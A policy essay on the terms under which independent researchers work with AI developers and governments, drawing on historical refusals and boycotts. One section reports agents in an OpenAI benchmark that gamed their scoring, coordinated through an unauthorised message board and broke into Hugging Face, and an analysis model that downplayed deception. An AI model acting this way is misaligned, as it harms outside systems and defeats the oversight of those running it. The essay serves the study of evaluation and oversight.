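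A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The review recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

George Davida was outvoted on the review scheme, and his clearest victory concerned his own patent. An obituary quoted in *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars* (Gutmann, 2026) is therefore too generous in crediting his "win" over the NSA with making online banking possible.

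The cryptographers had better formal terms than most AI evaluators get today, because they could ignore a request to cut something. However, the government making the requests had recently threatened one of them with prison. A company that dislikes a publication can sue or withdraw access, but it cannot prosecute anyone.

#### Secret orders to companies

Government secrecy can also discourage researchers from working with companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, helped set up the Global Network Initiative in 2008. Its members included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies, along with human-rights groups, investors and academics. Its most important job was to audit how the companies protected users' privacy and free expression.

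The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) resigned from the Global Network Initiative in October 2013, after leaked documents revealed the extent of NSA surveillance. EFF (2013) explained in its resignation letter that member companies could not talk about the secret orders they had received from the US government. It no longer believed that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that governments had created in secret. It was also unwilling to sign joint statements that relied on what the companies told it about their own security.

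EFF objected that the law could force an honest company to give an auditor a misleading picture. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith. It acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the government's interference, and it credited initiatives like this one with making companies more aware of human rights. It also offered to keep sharing information under its own name.

The same thing could happen in an AI assessment. Apollo Research and Transluce have negotiated the right to tell readers when OpenAI refuses them information, but they can use that right only if they know something is missing. If a government had forbidden OpenAI to mention one use of a model, the company might have to leave it out of the records without explanation. There is no public evidence that this has happened to an AI evaluator. An evaluator could still ask, before signing, whether the company is free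 to say when it is withholding something for legal reasons.

### Use: the pledge against "Star Wars"

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was President Reagan's plan for a space-based defence against nuclear missiles. In the spring of 1985 the Pentagon began recruiting academics to work on it and soon received about 3,000 inquiries, which it advertised to other potential researchers as a sign of overwhelming enthusiasm.

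Many physicists objected to being counted as supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In May 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign against accepting SDI money, Physics Today reported that July. Organisers at Cornell and the University of Illinois turned the campaign into a national pledge. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text published by the American Physical Society.

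Researchers boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) mainly because they thought it was "ill conceived and dangerous" and that taking part would lend it their universities' good name while the government was trying to win support in Congress. John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois and one of the boycott's organisers, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the overriding reason was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection.

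By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In the country's top 20 physics departments, 57% of the faculty had signed. The total later reached almost 7,000.

James Ionson, chief scientist of the SDI office, said most of the pledge's signatories worked in fields the programme didn't need. The office's spokesman said it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. Gronlund conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. But the pledge was meant mainly to persuade the public and Congress, and for that purpose the signatures mattered more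 than leaving the Pentagon short of scientists.

#### What physicists thought

A petition doesn't show what people who didn't sign it think. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme, therefore paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory.

| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |
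| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |

The physicists also considered SDI a step in the wrong direction, by 54% to 29%. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. More of the physicists approved than disapproved of several other weapons systems, and 47% approved of Reagan's overall performance, so their opposition wasn't simply hostility to weapons or to him.

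The support for laboratory research is surprising when so many physicists were refusing to do it. The pledge was most popular in elite departments, while the poll covered the whole profession, which may explain part of the difference. A physicist could also think somebody should study missile defence but not want to do it herself, particularly if the Pentagon would count her as a supporter. The poll is forty years old and covered only physicists, so we can't use it to estimate how many AI researchers would refuse defence work. It does show that people can oppose a programme without opposing all research on it.

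Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina described his deep concern about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues. This objection has little force against an individual who turns down a grant, since she is exercising her own academic freedom. It is stronger against a campaign, because a graduate student who wanted SDI money would have found it awkward to apply in a department where most of the professors had promised to refuse it.

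Refusing was also easier for some scientists than others. Those at government and industrial laboratories circulated their own letter, which asked Congress to limit the programme but did not include a pledge to refuse funding. They had little control over where their funding came from, and some might have had to resign to keep such a pledge.

### Doubt: the facial recognition walkout

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code of conduct for facial recognition. In June 2015 all nine advocates who had taken part throughout walked out together, including representatives of EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

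In a joint statement published by EFF (2015), the signatories said that, at a minimum, people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they have never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name. They said industry representatives would not agree to this, or to any other specific situation in which a company should need a person's permission.

Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed the design of the talks. Grant, who represented the Consumer Federation of America, argued that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might limit their business. The code was voluntary, and if the talks failed the companies could carry on as before.

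Another of the nine, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, said that most leading companies already left facial recognition off until a customer turned it on. He complained that the trade associations were defending a weaker standard than their own members followed, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. If he was right, asking for less would not have solved the advocates' problem, because the associations were refusing even what many companies already did.

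The NTIA said it was disappointed but would continue with the remaining participants (International Association of Privacy Professionals, IAPP). Bedoya replied that the process would be an "industry" one without the consumer groups. The remaining participants finished a year later, on 15 June 2016 (NTIA, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*). Trade groups praised their three-page code, but many of the groups that had left called it weak (National Law Review, *NTIA Multistakeholder Group Reaches Consensus on Best Practices*, 2016).

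The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) argued that the resulting code confirmed that the advocates had been right to leave. But the code may have been weak partly because they were no longer there to argue, so it is not very good evidence. The 16 months before the walkout are better evidence, because the advocates had tested the process with about the easiest case they could think of and got nowhere.

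Researchers may have similar doubts about a government AI institute that asks for their advice. The Kenyan researchers who wrote tasks for the 2025 joint test of AI agents could ask how much say Kenya would have in the next one.

### Fear: American visa bans

Governments have long been able to punish critics by denying them funding. In July 1985, Donald Hicks, a Defense Department official, said at his Senate confirmation hearing that he was not keen to see the department's money go to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims", even for basic research. A physicist who spoke against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) therefore risked losing grants for unrelated work.

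Since 2025 some foreign researchers have had to worry about being kept out of the United States. That May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials he considered responsible for censoring Americans. The internal memo behind the policy covered any foreign national "complicit in" censorship, as well as their immediate families. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes how the State Department used the policy.

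The first targets were a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court, several of his colleagues and some of their relatives, who lost their visas in July 2025. In December the department told consular officers to check the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for a visa that technology companies commonly use, and to try to find applicants ineligible if they had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety".

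On 5 December the European Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, who had warned Elon Musk that X could face penalties under European law.
- Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X had sued over its research.
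- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps people who suffer abuse online to get it removed and to take legal action.

Ahmed was already living in the United States as a permanent resident. Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier without warning him, and Ahmed had to get an emergency court order to avoid detention.

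Rubio accused the five of leading organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. Some of them had done more than research. Ahmed's group, for instance, pressed advertisers and platforms to act on its findings. But the US First Amendment protects campaigning as well as research. On 14 July 2026 the court found that the policy probably violated the amendment by penalising people for their views, and suspended the policy while the case continues. The Knight First Amendment Institute and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, brought the case for a coalition of about 500 researchers and organisations in 47 countries, according to the institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026).

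The coalition told the court that some of its non-citizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or withdrawn from its work, and that a few planned to leave the country. It also said that American members had lost collaborators. The coalition may have exaggerated these effects to help win its case. But it also suspended its in-person events in the United States and planned an additional summit to protect its international members, and the considerable cost of doing so makes it less likely that it exaggerated their fear.

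The policy was aimed at work on social media, and none of the five tested AI models. It might still affect AI evaluators from abroad, because AI companies also employ people in compliance and in trust and safety. A foreign researcher who had held one of those jobs had reason to hesitate before taking a post in the United States, with the government or any other employer.

The policy also gives researchers a reason to avoid working with governments outside the United States. The European fine prompted the State Department to act, and it then punished campaigners as well as a former official. Suppose a German academic finds a flaw in an American chatbot and the European Commission asks her to give evidence. She has to consider whether she will need to visit the United States for a conference or to see a co-author or relative. The court's order reduces this risk for now, but it is preliminary,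 so researchers cannot rely on it when planning their careers.

### The secret American testing framework

In early August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before companies release them, but described it only in general terms. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) complained that the public did not know what the framework contained, which companies were taking part or what legal authority it rested on.

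Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It accused the government of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government released 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the government's speed but found very little information in the pages.

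Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the documents that mattered most. On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all. It had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

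- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority.
- 46 pages of messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The office argued that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality and the protection given to legal advice and internal deliberation. It said it could not separate out and release any part of any record.

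The government's reasons for secrecy are plausible for the list of partners, because if a model is good at finding security flaws, naming the organisations with early access would show foreign spies whom to target. It is harder to see why every line of the framework has to be secret. The companies taking part presumably know the rules already, and a government can usually say whether a process is voluntary and who makes the final decision without revealing how it tests for a dangerous capability. No court appears to have ruled on the government's reasons yet.

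Nothing public shows whether the framework has any role for independent evaluators. The government said it drew the trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists, so the partners are probably customers, not researchers. If officials invited a university group to help, its members would have to ask whether they could publish, who would see their results, and whether a poor result could delay a model's release. Princeton's researchers, by contrast, could read Facebook's contract before they decided not to sign it.

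Protect Democracy's objection is partly political. Allen argues that this administration has used regulation to make companies compete for favourable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Influence over which models reach the market would give officials another way to do both. A researcher who shares this worry could refuse to help even if the tests were excellent, because officials might use an accurate finding as an excuse to hold back a company they disliked while ignoring the same fault in another. The government has withheld the records that might show whether this worry is realistic.

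### What NIST asks of its partners

Researchers can read more of what the US government expects from partners of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops ways to measure AI. In 2023 NIST announced a consortium linked to its AI Safety Institute and open to companies, universities and nonprofits. The consortium's terms have since changed twice.

In March 2025 NIST sent partners new instructions that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content comes from, and asked one group to develop testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

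Political bias in chatbots is a legitimate subject, and a government is entitled to choose what it funds. But a researcher who had joined to study discrimination was now on a project that no longer involved her expertise. She might also wonder whether the next administration would change the project's focus again.

In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, a change FedScoop described as continuing a trend away from safety. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment to their agreements. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, lists six areas of work. Most are technical and uncontroversial, such as drafting standards and templates for documenting models. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security.

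One of the six, a joint project with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, might raise the same objection as the Star Wars money. It covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. Academics study these problems for many reasons, but NIST's stated goal is to make the models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. A computer scientist who would happily make chatbots more accurate might not want to do it for intelligence agencies.

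#### Permission to speak

The amended agreement also limits what members may say publicly about the consortium. NIST provides a short approved statement, tells members not to make "any further public statements", and warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they do. They may repost news about NIST's AI work only if it came from NIST. If they plan to publish something like an op-ed, they should first send NIST the draft to review and clear.

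Few universities would accept a strict reading of this, which would prevent them from telling anyone why they were unhappy with the consortium. It might even require a professor to clear an article criticising the government's AI policy, because NIST's answer about op-eds is not limited to op-eds about the consortium.

NIST probably intends a narrower restriction. It was answering a question about announcing membership on LinkedIn, and the approved statement stresses that NIST does not endorse any product. NIST's sample agreement for an unrelated food-testing consortium also supplies approved wording for public statements. The restriction therefore looks more like standard protection against companies advertising a government endorsement than a plan to silence AI researchers.

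Even a standard clause can be bad for a critic. A food company loses little by using only an approved sentence to describe its membership, but an AI researcher may have joined partly to tell the public how the government is testing AI. The food consortium's agreement also stops members from publishing their own results until the consortium has published everyone's together. Researchers thinking of joining the AI consortium may want to check for a similar rule.

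No organisation appears to have announced that it left because of the amendment. The clause would make it hard for an organisation to explain why it was leaving, at least until it had left.

### The case for working with a government

The governments' strongest argument is that they know things outsiders don't. In the cryptography dispute, the NSA feared that academics would show foreign governments the flaws in their own codes or help them break American ones. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes that would have to last until 2030. An academic could not have known which old machines a new theorem might endanger. The nine members of the study group could not check the NSA's claim either, because they had no security clearances.

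A biologist may be able to tell that a chatbot has described a dangerous procedure correctly, but intelligence officials may know whether any terrorist group is trying to carry it out and which step has been holding the group back. A researcher who never sees that evidence could overestimate or underestimate the danger. If she gets a clearance and sees it, she may be unable to explain her conclusion in public, and readers will have to take it on trust.

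Secrecy can also weaken security. Wallerstein noted that businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves against fraud and sabotage, so suppressing research could have left the country more exposed. Keeping a flaw in a widely used AI model secret could likewise leave people exposed when they could have protected themselves.

He also doubted that the NSA's scheme would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI research is much larger, so a government that reviewed it the same way would have to read far more papers and would misjudge them more often.

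A government can also force a company to do what it would refuse to do for a researcher. Legislators can require a developer to disclose its training records, for example, while an academic who is refused them can only complain. For now, the US government mostly relies on consent. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The center renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit directives from the Secretary of Commerce. The agreements give its staff access that few academics could get, but a politician can change the terms.

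Some researchers are also nervous about the power to compel, since a government can use it on them as well as on companies. The secrecy order against Davida and the visa bans both relied on existing laws. The risk depends a good deal on who the researcher is. An American professor who helps write a standard for documenting models has little to fear and can normally resign if she dislikes the result. A foreign researcher who needs a visa, or anyone whose work could become classified, is at much greater risk.

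Some nonprofits have chosen to cooperate. OpenMined signed a research agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work on ways to evaluate AI while protecting private information, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. OpenMined's main product is open-source software that lets organisations compute together without handing over their data. Because anyone can inspect that software, OpenMined has less reason to worry about secrecy than a group that publishes critical reports.

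## What does refusing cost, and has it ever changed the terms?

A researcher who turns down an access agreement gives up what she would have learned inside the company. If nobody takes her place, the public never learns it either. METR's 2026 investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of the size of this loss. METR let both companies redact its reports and still published findings that nobody could have reached from outside.

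### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the agents also broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to find out what had happened.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents left each other messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging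 Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators could also explain the motive. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

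Hugging Face could see the agents intruding on its own systems but not their reasoning. To examine that, the investigators needed a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, both of which only OpenAI could supply.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit. It provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell what the search had missed. They raised this in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good argument for accepting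 imperfect terms, since anyone who had refused the first visit would not have been there to ask for more access.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

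The limits on scope probably kept more from readers than the redactions did. According to The Decoder, METR had publicly called for outside experts to have broad access after serious incidents, including to run the models and analyse their training data. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about a period of less than three weeks, and readers got a detailed account of one week in July. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised the company's own systems after the period METR could examine.

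The investigators stood by their conclusions, but they also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions.

### The assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used internal test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

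This estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

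On 20 November METR published tests of publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. An outsider can run tests like these and plot the results over time, but cannot tell from the plot whether a company improved faster because it bought more chips, hired more people or had better AI helping its staff. METR needed Anthropic's internal figures to separate those causes.

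Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR did publish a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

It is also hard to tell from this episode how well Anthropic tolerates bad news. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors may well have liked hearing that its research had doubled in speed. A finding that also alarmed investors would be a better test of that tolerance.

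### What outsiders can find without permission

Outsiders have made important discoveries without special access. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It found that programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Because the products were on sale, the researchers needed no access agreement, and no company could redact the paper. IBM and Microsoft responded by improving their products.

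The same method would not have worked for the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Customers could not have tested this model at any stage, which supports Apollo Research's argument that tests of a finished model come too late.

Apollo Research also argues that an evaluator can study training records that are too sensitive to publish and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without revealing anything to competitors. Developers will always know more about their own training runs, but an evaluator can build expertise in detecting scheming and use it at several companies. Apollo concedes that this works only if such reviews become normal, since one cooperative developer cannot keep a specialist team busy. Readers who see only the conclusion have to rely completely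 on the evaluator's competence and independence.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. The investigation at OpenAI shows why this is a problem. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of model usage for free. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to side with the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them.

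They also thought nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI. An evaluator who gets a huge amount of data and a few days to read it may therefore gain less than the word "access" suggests, and so give up less by refusing. Refusing 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal figures would have meant giving up much more.

### If strict evaluators refuse, who replaces them?

A developer may also get a report despite the refusal. If strict evaluators refuse, it can hire a lenient one and announce that outsiders have examined its models. The public then loses the better report, and the developer keeps its terms.

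Whether refusing changes the terms depends on how much each evaluator's report is worth to the developer. Suppose a credible evaluator's report is worth 10, but the evaluator will work only on better terms, under which the developer loses secrecy and control worth 4, for a net gain of 6. If a lenient evaluator accepts the existing terms and its report is worth 7, the developer hires the lenient evaluator. If the public distrusts that report and it is worth only 3, the developer does better by accepting the credible evaluator's terms.

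The units are arbitrary, but changing the numbers shows what the result depends on.

| Situation | Gain from the credible report | Gain from the lenient report | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts the lenient report | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 | Hires the lenient evaluator |
| Everyone discounts it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 | Concedes the terms |
| Half the audience discounts it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 | Concedes the terms |
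| Everyone discounts it, but better terms cost 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 3 | Hires the lenient evaluator |

Only part of the audience has to notice the difference. If a share s of the audience discounts the lenient report, it is worth 7 − 4s to the developer, which is less than 6 once s is above a quarter. This assumes that the developer cares about all readers equally. If it cares mostly about investors, and they accept the report, the opinion of specialists who discount it will have little effect on the developer.

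The developer is also less likely to concede when the terms do it more harm. If it loses 6 instead of 4 by accepting them, it gains only 4 overall, and more than three-quarters of the audience would have to discount the lenient report before it would concede. Evaluators therefore have a better chance of winning terms that do the developer little harm, such as the right to tell readers about redactions, than terms that might reveal its training methods to a competitor. If the developer would lose more than 10 by accepting a condition, it will refuse even when no lenient evaluator exists, and do without outside evaluators, because in most places the law does not require them.

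The example so far has only one credible evaluator. If a second accepts the existing terms, the developer gets the full 10 and concedes nothing. Credible evaluators who accept poor terms may be a bigger obstacle in practice than lenient ones, because an evaluator can honestly believe that poor access is better than none. METR's results at OpenAI suggest this belief is sometimes correct. A refusal is therefore likely to change the terms only if most credible evaluators join it, or if somebody else makes the developer's report worthless without their participation.

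Refusal by large numbers of researchers can also fail to change the terms. In the 1980s, thousands of physicists and other academics pledged to refuse missile-defence money, but the Pentagon still received far more proposals than it could fund.

### The medical journals' ultimatum

Medical researchers had a similar problem with drug companies, which paid for trials and often wrote contracts that let them control the results. In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular blood transfusions. She came to believe the drug was losing its effect in some patients and wanted to warn those in her trials. The drug's maker, Apotex, disagreed with her interpretation. In 1996 it ended the trials and threatened to sue her if she disclosed her concerns, relying on a confidentiality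 clause she had signed. She told her patients anyway and published her findings in 1998.

Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, compared a popular thyroid drug with cheaper versions and found them equivalent. She withdrew her paper from *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, shortly before publication in 1995, because her contract required the manufacturer's consent to publish and the university would not defend her if the company sued. The paper appeared in 1997.

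In September 2001 the editors of several leading medical journals, including *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Lancet*, published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. They said they would not publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They also told authors not to sign contracts that interfered with their access to the data or their freedom to publish, and said some journals would ask for a signed statement about this.

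The editors had an advantage over an individual researcher. Olivieri could refuse a contract, but the company could look for another doctor to run the trial. A company that wanted doctors to prescribe its drug had few good substitutes for the journals those doctors read most. Doctors would notice if an important trial appeared somewhere obscure, and because the editors acted together, a company could not simply take its paper to another leading journal. The editors therefore made a trial done on bad terms less valuable.

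The immediate results were disappointing. For *A National Survey of Provisions in Clinical-Trial Agreements between Medical Schools and Industry Sponsors* (2002), Kevin Schulman and colleagues interviewed officials at American medical schools in the months after the editorial and found that the schools' contracts with drug companies often fell short of the editors' standards. Many of those contracts dated from before the policy, so this was a harsh test of it.

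*Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello et al., 2005) found that most medical schools said they would not let a sponsor decide whether results were published. But many would still let the sponsor draft the paper, and schools disagreed about whether it could insert its own statistical analysis. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show how much difference the editors' policy made. Embarrassment over cases like Olivieri's had also given universities their own reasons to tighten contracts. The policy probably made it easier for a university's lawyers to reject a clause, since they could tell the company that signing it would put publication at risk, but it did not end sponsors' influence over papers.

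A later demand by many of the same editors worked much better. In 2004 they announced that they would soon stop publishing trials that researchers had not listed in a public register before enrolling patients. The number of registered trials rose sharply around the deadline in September 2005. Pressure from legislators and a lawsuit against a drug company over hidden results may have contributed, but given the timing, the editors' deadline was probably a large part of the cause.

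Enforcement explains much of the difference. An editor can quickly look up a trial in a public register, but rarely sees the contract between a university and a drug company and must rely on the author's account of it. AI evaluators who want others to enforce their conditions should probably start with ones that outsiders can check, such as publishing the terms of access before the work begins, as Transluce did.

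They would also need somebody to fill the role of the journals. METR and Apollo publish on their own websites, and a developer can put a lenient evaluator's report on its own website just as easily. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 shows that more than 100 people in the field agree on minimum conditions, and some of them lead evaluation organisations that developers want to work with. One of its demands was that evaluators be able to communicate directly with a company's board. Two months later, Transluce obtained the right to give its full findings to a board committee at the OpenAI Foundation. The letter may have led to this, but OpenAI could have been planning to offer it anyway.

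### The corn scientists' complaint

American seed companies sell maize genetically modified to produce its own insecticide. In the 2000s, anyone who bought the seed had to accept a licence that generally prohibited research on it. University entomologists needed the company's permission to test whether insects were becoming resistant to the crop, even when it grew in the fields around them. The companies gave permission in many cases, but they could refuse or ask to approve the results before publication.

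In February 2009, 26 corn-insect scientists complained about this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which decides whether companies may sell such crops. They said the licences prevented independent research on many important questions, so the agency was making its decisions with too little information. They withheld their names because they feared the companies would cut them off, although some later spoke openly to the press.

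The scientists put pressure on the companies without boycotting them, and many depended on the companies' cooperation. They told a regulator that it should have less confidence in the evidence it was receiving. The companies had to worry that the regulator would agree and start asking for independent data.

The companies soon changed their terms. Later in 2009, after talks with the scientists, the American Seed Trade Association published principles for research on seed already on sale. Under these principles, companies would sign general agreements with universities, whose scientists could then study the seed and publish their results without seeking approval for each project. The association could not enforce the principles, and scientists still needed an agreement between their university and each company. Seed not yet on the market remained under the companies' control.

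The protest probably explains much of the industry's concession, since the scientists had been unhappy for years and the industry published its principles within months of their complaint. Newspaper coverage of the dispute had also embarrassed an industry that wanted the public to trust modified crops. The concession was also fairly easy to make, because competitors could already buy and examine the seed, so letting universities study it revealed few secrets.

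In AI, the closest equivalent to seed on sale is a released model that anyone can use. A developer would give up little by promising not to sue or ban people who test such models, and a complaint to a regulator that relied on the developer's own tests might be enough to win that promise. The developer would give up much more by granting access to unreleased models and training records, and the corn scientists did not get similar access to unreleased seed.

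## What arrangements would let independent researchers say yes?

The Princeton researchers might well have signed Facebook's contract if someone else had decided what counted as confidential. Most proposals for improving AI evaluation would also take a decision away from the developer, such as who does the testing, what testers may see or which passages they must cut from their reports. Developers could adopt some of these proposals now, but the more ambitious ones would require a law.

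### Letting someone else choose and pay the evaluator

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and three co-authors, sets out a detailed plan for this:

1. A law makes developers pay into a common fund, with larger fees for those whose models need more evaluation.
2. An administrator picks a qualified organisation for each assessment and pays it. Neither developers nor evaluators have a role in governing the fund.
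3. The organisation sends its full findings to the developer and to an oversight body.
4. Some of the money stays in reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators can veto.

An evaluator would then have no reason to go easy on a developer in the hope of more work. The best evidence for this is the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more honestly under a similar system. Kalkar and colleagues rely instead on examples from other industries, such as the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. Those examples show that a government can make an industry pay for its own scrutiny, but not that this makes the scrutiny more accurate.

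A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start one with money from its founding members. But evaluators would depend on the developers' industry body choosing to renew their funding each year. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts the company has removed or left up, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust and cannot take it back, but the board needs further payments from Meta to keep going.

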